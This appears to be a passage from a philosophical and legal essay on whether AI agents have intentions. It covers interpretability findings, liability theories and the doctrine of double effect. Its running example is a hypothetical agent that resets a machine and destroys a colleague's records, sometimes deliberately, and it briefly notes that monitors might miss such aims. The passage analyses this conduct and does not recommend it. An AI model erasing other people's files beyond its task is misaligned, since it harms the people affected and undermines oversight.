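The researchers also searched for heads whose activity depended on the relation and not on the format, and added up their outputs to make what they call concept vectors. These heads were almost entirely different, and in every model the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind had at most four in common.

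To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave a model three examples of opposites, then two of translation into French, and then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added each vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
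|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of the French *sucré*, 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

So a function vector is only partly abstract. It works for words that weren't in the examples, but it also carries instructions about how to answer. Someone who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention whether they say it or tick a box. The concept vectors come closer to this kind of abstraction, but they usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and hardly any effect when the prompt contained no examples. The states that best meet the mark of abstraction are therefore not the ones that direct the model most strongly.

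This also matters for monitoring an agent. If engineers learn to recognise the aim "erase files" from typed commands, they might miss it when the agent is filling in a form.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The second candidate comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, using a method called circuit tracing. Researchers build a simplified copy of a model by replacing some of its parts with components trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but with far fewer units active at once. A person can often interpret these units, called features, and trace how they affect one another. An output feature directly changes the probability of particular tokens.

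In one experiment, the language model Claude continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". It could have chosen each word as it came and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked the last word in advance and written towards it.

The evidence favours the second explanation. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second line. Activating this feature made "rabbit" a likely ending, and suppressing it made "rabbit" unlikely. The feature also influenced the words leading up to the ending. The researchers traced part of its activation to a feature for words that rhyme with "it", which also activated alternatives such as "habit".

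Williams considers this fairly strong evidence of planning. The aim of finding a rhyme led to suitable means, and the word chosen as a means then constrained the rest of the line. The feature also concerns later output, though only one line of verse ahead, which is far less than a person's long-term plans cover.

Of the marks of intention, commitment is the hardest for both candidates to meet. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both affected what Claude wrote. Even at the last word, the network produces only a probability for each possible token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "rabbit" has a probability of 70%, about three poems in ten will end with another word. Williams concludes that the features bias the result but do not determine it.

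Some other state in the network may settle what the system will do, and researchers may yet find it. Williams suspects the problem is more fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is often enough for the task.

An agent that writes down its plan could hold part of its commitment in the text. Once it has written "reset the machine at half past five", it rereads that sentence at every later step, but not the alternatives it never wrote. Someone who examined only the network's features would miss that part of the commitment.

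### Doubts about directive function

It is also less clear than it first seems that these states have the function of directing behaviour. A part's function can mean simply what it does in a larger system or, in a stricter sense, what it is there to do. Pumping blood is the heart's function in the stricter sense because it helped animals' ancestors to survive.

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text, without writing anything themselves. A feature that helps a model predict rhymes might therefore produce rhymes only as a by-product. If developers later train the model on text it generates, this training may select features because of what those features make the model write. Williams thinks some models may have directive states in the stricter sense, while others have them only in the weaker one.

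The same state can also have different functions at different times. A model processes a whole prompt before it begins to answer, so a feature that becomes active during that processing can't yet be producing any words and may only be helping the model represent what it has read. In the running case, a feature for erasing files might become active because a colleague's message mentions deleted files, which wouldn't show that the agent intended to erase anything.

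### From representing the world to pursuing a goal

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask more generally whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into two questions, whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

On the first part, they argue that models meet five conditions drawn from different philosophical theories: their internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, namely training. For the first condition, they describe Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes predicted from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black,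 white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

But a model can represent a board without trying to win. To count a model as having beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein also require its outputs to be stable enough that the pursuit of a goal best explains them. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, so they leave the question open. They contrast their approach with that of Cappelen and Dever, who argue directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

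*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Zina Ward, 2026) asks when a state that shapes what a system does is a representation and when it is only a trigger. (This is not the Ward who proposed the causal definition.) A nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract, but saying that it represents the command "contract" adds nothing to the explanation. By contrast, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the animal to grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions, depending on the object. Saying that this state represents grasping explains how the monkey can grasp things under such varied conditions.

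Zina Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain states that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, because they contribute to nearly everything the person does. A state that has always produced the same movement still meets the second condition if it would have produced a different one when something was in the way.

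The "rabbit" feature seems to pass this test, because many different second lines could end in that word. The function vector from multiple-choice questions does worse and is closer to a trigger. Adding it to a prompt that called for a word made the model more likely to write an opening bracket, as if the model were still answering the original questions.

The test depends on what counts as a different behaviour. If a heart beating 80 times a minute is behaving differently from one beating 90 times, then the heart has several ways of pumping blood, and its beating would count as a representation. Zina Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation could determine which differences matter, or that two behaviours could count as different only if the part of the system that responds to the state treats them differently. Neither reply is fully worked out. An engineer who applied the test to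 an AI agent would have to decide, for example, whether two spellings of the same reset command were two behaviours or one.

### What looking inside may leave undecided

Friedman and Duede doubt that this kind of research can identify mental states. Researchers list the features of a belief, desire or intention, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has that attitude. Friedman and Duede object that the same findings may also fit other attitudes.

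One example is acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. In version B, the agent might accept that the disk is full because checking would take too long. Belief and acceptance could both affect the agent's behaviour, and the same probe could detect both. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the consequences of a mistake, because a belief should respond to evidence and not to those consequences. If the agent only accepted that the disk was full, it might decide to check once it learned that a mistake would be serious.

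Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for Williams's verdict on commitment. People who have settled on a plan often keep a second one in reserve, and may carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open. A poet who has decided on "rabbit" could word the line so that "habit" would still fit. So the influence of the second word doesn't show that the model is uncommitted to the first. They conclude that researchers should start from how models behave in many contexts, varying the prompts, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

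The best reply is that researchers can vary the context and examine the model's internals at the same time. For example, they could raise the stakes and see whether this changes the state that represents the full disk, or only the agent's decision to rely on it. Friedman and Duede don't object to examining internals, since their own proposal includes tools for studying them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) already combine the two methods in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. So the objection counts against examining a state in isolation, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone would be enough.

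The idea of a backup plan doesn't fully explain the rhyme either. It can explain why "habit" influences the middle of the line, but a backup should take over only when something goes wrong with the first plan. If the model sometimes draws "habit" as the last word even though "rabbit" still fits, nothing has gone wrong with the first plan. A person who switched plans that way would not have settled on a plan. Williams's interpretation seems better on this point, at least for a model that chooses its words by a random draw.

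### Describing the state behind the reset

Suppose the agent in the running case is a language model, and engineers want to specify its intention in version B, which is to erase the records to free space. They would have to name a pattern of activity in a particular model and say how to detect it. Since function vectors change with the format, the engineers would also have to say which kinds of task the detection method works for.

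Next they would have to specify the state's content. As the discussion of Anscombe showed, a state that precedes every reset might correspond to "speed up the machine" or to "clear the disk". Zina Ward's account suggests deciding between these by considering what the agent would do if someone disabled the reset command. If the state represented clearing the disk, the agent should look for other ways to free space, such as moving files elsewhere. If it represented speeding up the machine, the agent might stop other programs instead.

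The specification must also say when the state has to be active and what it has to do. The state should be active when the agent chooses the command, not only while it reads about deleted files, and it should influence that choice. The second requirement is needed because the agent in version A knows that the records will be lost, so it too may have an internal state that represents their loss, even if that state doesn't help to produce the reset.

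Imagine that engineers could separately switch off the state that directs the agent towards finishing the job and any state that represents erasing the records. With the values used earlier for the causal definition, where in version C the job is worth 6, the loss of the records 4, and a reset subtracts 1, one would expect these results:

| State switched off | Version A | Version B | Version C |
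|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the job | No reset | No reset | Reset |
| Erasing the records | Reset | No reset | Reset |
| Both | No reset | No reset | No reset |

The agent ordinarily behaves the same way in A, B and C, but the second row distinguishes A from B, and the first distinguishes A from C. In C, either aim is reason enough for the reset, so if engineers switched off only the wish to erase the records, the reset would still happen and the wish would look irrelevant. They would have to test combinations of states, just as the causal definition guarantees combinations of outcomes.

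No published experiment has produced such a table for an agent with a task of this kind. The two states might share components, so switching off one would disturb the other. Circuit tracing works on a simplified copy of the model, so engineers would have to confirm the results on the original.

They would also have to decide how much commitment an intention requires. Suppose, just before half past five, the network gives a 70% probability to resetting the machine at once and 30% to copying the records first, and the software randomly selects the reset. The log will contain a clear command, and the engineers may be able to trace everything that made it likely, but they might still find no state that committed the network to sending it.

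## The view that AI systems have no intentions, or that rules should not depend on them

If software picks a reset at random from a network's probabilities, and no state in the network was committed to resetting, one may doubt that anything chose the reset. Some philosophers conclude that AI systems have no intentions. Some legal scholars make a different claim, that rules for AI should not depend on a machine's intentions even if it has them. Neither claim implies the other. A regulator could believe that the agent in version B intended to erase the records and still see no reason to make the fine depend on that intention.

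### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not morally responsible for their outputs, because responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does. Such an agent must be able to take its actions as its own and must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about something for the agent itself and not only for an observer. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Someone who breaks a promise can later recognise having broken it, and can defend or regret that. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

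Keshet argues that a model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt does not show that it chooses between them, because a random draw makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. The same applies to a system that generates several answers and keeps the most common one, since it counts the answers without weighing the reasons for them.

This is right about randomness, but it does little to settle whether AI systems have intentions. Engineers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, and Keshet would not count the result as a choice either. A random draw also does not rule out commitment, because someone who tosses a coin to decide between two trains can then plan the day around the result. The argument therefore rests on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model.

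Keshet supports that claim partly by describing how models learn to predict the next token of human text, and adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true only of the first stage of training. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a later stage, in which a model attempts maths and coding problems and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. From these samples of its own output, it learns to abandon dead ends and try other approaches. This doesn't show that its states mean anything to it, but it does mean that what people tend to write next can't fully explain its behaviour.

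Keshet's conclusion also concerns responsibility, which requires more than intention does. A cat waiting at a mouse hole is trying to catch a mouse, although nobody thinks it has made a commitment it could be asked to justify. An engineer who wants to know what a reset was for is asking only what the system was trying to do in this sense.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny on other grounds that language models are autonomous agents. Drawing on theories that tie the mind to a living body, they argue that a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself through its own activity, and doesn't generate its own goals. The agent in the running case got its goal from the user, but in version B nobody told it to erase anything, so it could have chosen the means even if it couldn't have chosen the goal.

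### Intentions about other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) claims that language models can't form intentions about mental states, such as an intention to make someone believe something. Tiehen takes no position on whether they can form intentions in general.

The argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from statistics alone. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that a day was 71% more likely to be rainy when the local church had held prayers for rain within the past month. This correlation fits the explanation that prayer causes rain, but also the explanation that droughts lead people to pray and tend to end in rain. Since language models learn from statistical patterns in text, Tiehen infers that they don't understand causes. But understanding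 minds requires understanding causes, such as how beliefs and desires together produce actions. A system that doesn't understand causes therefore has no concept of a belief, and so can't intend to make anyone believe something.

If Tiehen is right, the agent couldn't lie to the colleague about the reset. That conclusion doesn't seem to affect versions A, B and C, because none of them involves an intention about anybody's mind. But Tiehen's premise would also rule out the intention in B. The agent in B erases the records to free space, so it must believe that erasing them will free space, and a system with no understanding of causes couldn't believe that.

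The premise is also doubtful for agents. Pearl's point applies to systems that only observe, whereas an agent that runs a command, reads the result and tries another is intervening. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about what language models can learn about causes. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a coherent causal model of mental states, which ordinary benchmarks don't test for, and found that it doesn't. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

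Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the kinds of intention that give words their meaning. Even if they are right and a model's reset command means nothing, a machine can still carry it out.

### The functional reply

One possible reply to these denials is that a state counts as a goal because of what it does in the system, whatever it is made of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is by definition an agent if we can predict much of its behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Keshet objects that such descriptions can be useful without being true.

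*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) avoids this objection by treating usefulness as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Gravity explains how objects move, which is evidence that gravity is real. Similarly, if attributing goals to an AI system explains its behaviour better than describing its algorithm does, that is evidence that it has goals. The algorithm doesn't rule them out, just as the activity of someone's neurons doesn't rule out explaining their vote by their political preferences.

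*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) supports part of this reply. It examines two common arguments against attributing minds to language models. One is that their humanlike behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and the other is that this behaviour has a simpler explanation. The paper finds neither argument conclusive. Keshet's appeal to next-token prediction is an argument of the second kind.

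List also proposes a test for whether a goal caused an action. A goal passes if the agent would not have acted without it and would act again with the same goal in similar circumstances. In version B, the aim of clearing the disk passes. In version C, with the values used earlier, neither aim passes, because the agent would have reset the machine for either one alone. As before, the solution to this problem of two sufficient reasons is to consider the aims together.

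List's position seems more convincing than Keshet's for the thin kind of intention that matters here. It also gives researchers something to look for, but it doesn't identify which intention an agent has. For example, "It wanted to finish the job" explains the reset equally well in all three versions.

### Objective standards and human responsibility

Some philosophers think an agent's intention doesn't affect whether its act is permissible, but the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) are concerned with who should pay and who should take precautions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they say they believe that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They worry that a company could escape liability by giving a task to a program, since many laws apply only to someone who acted with a certain intention.

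They would close this gap with two techniques that the law already uses. The first is to ascribe an intention. American tort law treats people who know that their act is substantially certain to cause harm as if they had wanted that harm, and Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The second is to judge conduct by an external standard such as reasonable care. Where the law requires proof that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already holds a person to a higher standard, as it does a trustee, they would apply the same standard when a program does the work.

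Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law considers states of mind for reasons that don't apply to programs. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. Programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. This argument would hold even if programs had intentions. But the companies behind the programs can fear liability. A developer that had to pay for every false statement might stop its model from discussing public figures at all. Requiring only reasonable precautions reduces that risk.

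When a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product. A court would ask whether the developer chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the list was false, or to compare it to a careless journalist, who is supposed to check sources. A user who publishes the list does have intentions, so the ordinary rules of defamation largely apply to that user.

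Arbel and colleagues object to holding only people liable. They imagine a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, only Wal-Mart would be liable. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, but the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone. AI agents likewise pursue goals that their users can't fully predict or monitor. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of corporation that people own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and people could sue it. An agent that needed those resources for its goals would have a reason to avoid causing harm.

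This is a good objection to placing all liability on people, but not to objective standards. A court could order such a corporation to pay for the colleague's records without finding out why the agent erased them. Criminal punishment would be harder to target because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, punishing a whole model would also punish instances of it that had done nothing wrong.

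### Measuring functional intentionality

Other proposals use a measurable substitute for intention. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes without treating the system as a person. Courts would consider how independently the system acts, whether it persists in pursuing a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Opacity and risk may be good reasons to hold someone liable, but they aren't evidence of what the system was trying to do.

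To test persistence, researchers asked an AI agent to build a working server with a login system, and obstructed it with missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all the obstacles were present than when they were mild, apparently because facing all of them led it to start again with a different approach. This is clear evidence of persistence, but it doesn't distinguish between versions A, B and C of finishing a job by six, because an agent could be equally persistent in each.

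Chiappetta and Mahari treat functional intentionality as a design property that developers can raise or lower by changing a system's memory, planning and access to tools. In their proposed test, evaluators look only at behaviour. They might interrupt a long task, for instance, and see whether the system returns to it. The system receives five scores, including one for foresight, and their average determines its level from 0 to 4. A higher level calls for closer oversight. A hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts scores 3.0 and so reaches level 3, where a lawyer might have to approve its most important clauses.

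The average can fall as a system becomes more dangerous. Suppose the agent in the running case scores 3 on everything, which puts it at level 3. Its developers then limit its planning so severely that its foresight score drops to 0. The average falls to 2.4, which is level 2, although the agent may no longer notice that a reset will destroy somebody's files. A regulator who looked only at the level would miss the problem. Chiappetta and Mahari would also report the separate scores, and they suggest restricting long tasks when foresight is weak. But even the full set of scores does not measure what the system is aiming at.

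### The corporate model

Courts decide what a corporation knew and intended, even though it has no mind. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an American appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. After a harm, a court would examine the system's reward function, objective and fine-tuning data as it might examine a company's policies. A reward for getting around copyright protection would be evidence that the developers specifically intended infringement. A goal such as maximising engagement regardless of the consequences might point to recklessness or negligence.

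The court would also check whether the system had predicted the harm, for example in a logged warning, and whether its safeguards were adequate. It would judge the safeguards by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose checking for other people's files costs $1 per reset, and without the check one reset in a hundred destroys files worth $1,000. The expected loss is $10 per reset, so leaving out the check is unreasonable in cases A, B and C.

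Mukherjee and Chang call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the system to the people who made it. The intention it finds is theirs, but the system may have learned a different goal from the one they wrote down. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that gets scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that it may urinate in the bedroom. If version C's wish to be rid of the records arose in a similar way, the reward function might not show it. A reward for finishing on time would not distinguish A from B either.

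The corporate model can also attribute knowledge that no part of the system had. Suppose the agent consists of two programs. One contains the information that a reset wipes the disk, and the other contains the information that the colleague's records are on it, but the programs never exchange this information. If we combine the two facts, we get the result that the system knew a reset would destroy the records. That may be a fair basis for making the operator pay, since the operator could have connected the two programs. But it is a false account of the decision, because the loss of the records played no part in it.

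### Rules for the reset

The table applies four possible rules to the running case. Only the last requires finding out what the agent intended, and its result for C uses the causal definition with the values given earlier.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy other people's files before a reset | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The operator pays for files its agent destroys | Pays | Pays | Pays |
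| Presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| The agent must not aim to erase other people's files | Kept | Broken | Broken |

The first two rules give the colleague most of what matters, which is keeping the records or being paid for them. They are also easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a copy exists without examining the agent. The third rule mentions intention but doesn't distinguish between the versions, because it counts every foreseeable side effect as intended.

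Rules are harder to write without reference to intention when an act is wrong because of its purpose. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2023 that would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind when an AI system breaks securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Spoofing is a difficult case because it means placing an order with the intent to cancel it and mislead other traders. Without that intent, the act is just placing an order and later cancelling it, which honest traders also do. A regulator could limit the share of orders a program may cancel, but that would catch some honest traders and miss spoofers who stayed under the limit.

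In the running case, the conduct rules treat A and C alike, because the agent does the same thing on the same kind of machine in both. An operator that has to pay each time its agent destroys files might investigate why, and engineers may want to know for safety reasons, but the rules don't require anyone to find out.

An inspector could partly distinguish A from B by checking whether the disk was full. But if the agent had wrongly believed the disk was full, the inspector would find plenty of free space and conclude that the loss was a side effect, when the agent had chosen it as a means.

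## Separating means from side effects

It makes no difference to the colleague whether the agent destroyed the records as a means or as a side effect, but according to the doctrine of double effect, the distinction can determine whether the reset was wrong. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. Philosophers credit it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people who kill an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save their own lives.

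The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a standard version, published by Joseph Mangan in 1949, with four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least not wrong.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. In version A, the agent intended only to finish the job, and losing the records did not help it do so. The reset therefore meets the second and third conditions. It may still be impermissible under the doctrine, because the job may not have been worth losing the records and the agent could have copied them first. In version B, the reset fails the third condition however valuable the job was. In version C,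 it fails the second if the agent intended the loss.

The doctrine owes some of its appeal to the trolley problem. A bystander who pulls the lever turns the trolley away from five people and towards one man. Turning a trolley is not wrong in itself, the bystander wants to save the five, and saving them is a serious reason to act. The man's death is not a means of saving them, since the five would be just as safe if his track were empty. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. His body would stop it, so the push fails the third condition, and many people think it is wrong.

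### The loop

In the loop variant, the side track loops back toward the five, so the trolley would kill them if the man's body did not stop it. Hitting him is now a means of saving them, so the doctrine should forbid pulling the lever. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) thinks the bystander may still pull it, because an extra piece of track can hardly make a major moral difference.

The philosopher Frances Kamm responds with a doctrine of triple effect, which separates acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes her example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they wouldn't give the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect the guests to feel indebted and help. So they give the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel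 that way. The causal definition discussed earlier gives the same result. If the guests were guaranteed to feel indebted with or without the party, the hosts would have no reason to cancel it, but they would have a reason if the fun were guaranteed in the same way.

Kamm holds that the bystander in the loop case turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a second threat, from behind, and the bystander acts because the man on the loop will block that threat, not in order to hit him. She supports this with Bratman's account of what intentions do. The bystander doesn't look for ways to hit the man, needn't give the trolley an extra push if it is about to jump over him, and could consistently try to rescue him.

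Liao has good answers. The bystander has the same reason to stop the trolley from either direction, so limiting the aim to preventing a collision from the front is artificial. Kamm's tests are also too strict. Suppose someone's mortal enemy asks for a tray of nuts, unaware that he is fatally allergic to some of them. The person sees a chance to kill him and passes the tray, but wouldn't try again if he left the nuts alone. The person still plainly intends to kill him. Likewise, the agent in version B could have erased the records in order to free space even if it would have given up after a failed erasure.

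In *What have I done?*, Chappell asks how the bystander would react if the trolley missed the man. In the original case the bystander would be relieved, but in the loop case the plan would have failed. This is a simple and convincing reason to count hitting the man as a means in the loop case. Anyone who still thinks the bystander may pull the lever there has to weaken the doctrine or give it up.

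The doctrine of double effect is a hard test for a specification because it may permit one act and forbid another even when both involve the same movements, the same results and the same certainty about those results. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes such a rule for an AI system, in a constitution for a "deontological agent". One article of the constitution makes it impermissible to intend harm as a means or an end, but potentially permissible to foresee it as a side effect. The article does not explain how to tell intended harm from a side effect.

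### Automating the doctrine

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the conditions into formulas that a theorem prover can check. Its logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, starts from axioms about events and the fluents they make true or false. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, such as whether someone is dead. The logic adds operators for obligation and for states such as knowledge, belief and intention. I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t, and O(a, t, σ, φ) means that a ought at time t to bring about φ in situation σ.

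The operators for knowledge, belief and intention need special rules. Suppose Moe owns the knife. An agent may know that the owner of the knife is the killer without knowing that Moe is the killer. A logic that treats knowledge as an ordinary relation lets one replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows Moe did it. Rao and Georgeff interpret belief and intention through possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead define each operator by the inferences it allows, so an agent does not automatically intend everything that is true in all the futures it has chosen.

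In the clauses below, Γ is the set of axioms about the world and the agent, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". The action α makes the fluents in α_I true and those in α_T false. The value of fluent f at time y is μ(f, y). A good fluent f_g has a positive value, and a bad fluent f_b has a negative one. The check covers effects up to time H.

F1: Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

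The axioms do not prove that the agent ought to refrain from the action.

F2: Γ ⊢ Σ_{y = t+1 … H} (Σ_{f ∈ α_I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f ∈ α_T} μ(f, y)) > γ

The value of what the action makes true minus the value of what it makes false, summed over every moment until H, exceeds a chosen positive amount γ. If H were six o'clock in the running example, the records would hardly count, because the colleague may not need them until next week.

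F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(f_g, y)) ∨ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f_b, y))

The agent intends at least one good effect, either making something good true or making something bad false.

F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f_b, y)) and Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f_g, y))

The axioms do not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.

F4: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(f_b, t₁), Holds(f_g, t₂))

No bad effect is a means to a good one. The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to", and similar formulas cover effects in which something stops being true.

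F1 and F3b require only that a proof is missing. An engineer who forgot to record a bad intention would therefore get the same result as one who had established that the agent didn't have it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the action at all, but leave it out because it needs difficult counterfactual reasoning.

To define ▷, they consider whether the good effect would still occur without the things involved in the bad one:

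Γ ⊢ ▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) iff t₂ > t₁ and [Γ ⊢ Holds(f, t₁) ∧ Holds(g, t₂)] ⇒ [Γ∖f ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)]

Here Γ∖f is Γ without the axioms that mention any object named in f. (In print, F1 has an extra ¬ before O, and the formula for ▷ keeps the axioms it should remove. Both look like slips, since neither fits the accompanying explanation.) Thomson considered almost the same test, asking whether the bystander could still have saved the five if the man had vanished beforehand.

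Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track. The agent could throw a switch in one case and push a man in the other. The program allowed the switch but rejected the push because it violated F4. Simulating the action took 1.1 seconds for the switch, with 39 formulas, and 0.8 seconds for the push, with 38. Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The prover took another 0.49 seconds to confirm F4 for the switch and 0.055 seconds to find the violation for the push.

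The paper did not test the program on the loop case. It interprets the doctrine of triple effect as allowing harm as a means when the agent doesn't explicitly intend it, which suggests dropping F4, the condition that forbids harm as a means, and keeping the rest. But the push violates only F4, so the program would then allow the push as well. F3b wouldn't rule it out because the program derives the agent's intentions from its obligations. The only relevant obligation was to save the two people, so the program wouldn't count the harm as intended.

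The definition of ▷ also makes mistakes in both directions. In the dentist example, the bad effect is the patient's pain and the good one is the patient's filled tooth. Without the patient there would be no filled tooth, so the pain wrongly counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes unintuitive when both effects involve the same object. The definition makes the opposite mistake in Version B, because the records are in the way rather than useful like the man whose body stops a trolley. Without the records, the disk would have had room and the job would have finished on time, so erasing them does not count as a means. It would count if a separate axiom stated that the disk was full without mentioning the records.

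Engineers can also apply the clauses to a system built differently, provided it exposes what it intends and what it is prohibited from doing. Its utility function is not enough. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Both hit the dog, but only the car that doesn't intend to kill it complies with the doctrine. A planning program with an explicit goal can easily supply its intentions. A system that only maximises reward would need a description of the world broken down into separate facts, some of them marked as goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider a black box impossible to verify, because anyone who asked it about its intentions would have to trust its answers.

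### The closeness problem

Even a system that exposed all its intentions might describe them in a way that left out the harm. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined explorers with dynamite, trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the exit. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote her discussion of the excuse that the explorers wanted only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought that supporters of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would struggle to explain how close a harm must be to what someone aims at before it counts as intended. The definition of ▷ would accept the excuse, because the exit would have been clear without the man.

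Some supporters of the doctrine accept fine distinctions of this kind. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone whose only defence against an attacker is a flame-thrower. On a view close to Aquinas's, this person can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. In a less sympathetic example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a gunman is hired to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo. That mammal is the zookeeper, and the gunman argues that he intended only to kill a mammal.

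Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, shows that the problem can arise from a careful test for means. He compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to lower the enemy's morale, with a tactical bomber, who destroys a factory knowing that the raid will kill just as many. The test is whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. If only that belief changes, neither would, because the terror bomber still expects morale to fall. If they also revise their beliefs about everything causally connected with the deaths, both would, because the tactical bomber will infer that the factory survives. The test separates them only if they revise their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not about the causes. An intervention in a causal model makes this kind of change, which is why protecting the records distinguished version A from version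 B.

But the terror bomber doesn't need the civilians to be dead. He needs their bodies to be "inoperative", as Bennett puts it, long enough for people to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. By the same test, he intends only this temporary condition and merely foresees that it will be permanent. Bennett finds no way around this result and thinks it makes the idea of an intended means look absurd.

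### One variable or two

The causal definitions have the same weakness. In the original model of version B, the reset erases the records and the erasure lets the job finish, so E = R and J = E. Now replace E with two variables, S for "space freed" and L for "records lost". The reset causes both, but only the free space helps the job:

S = R, L = R, J = S

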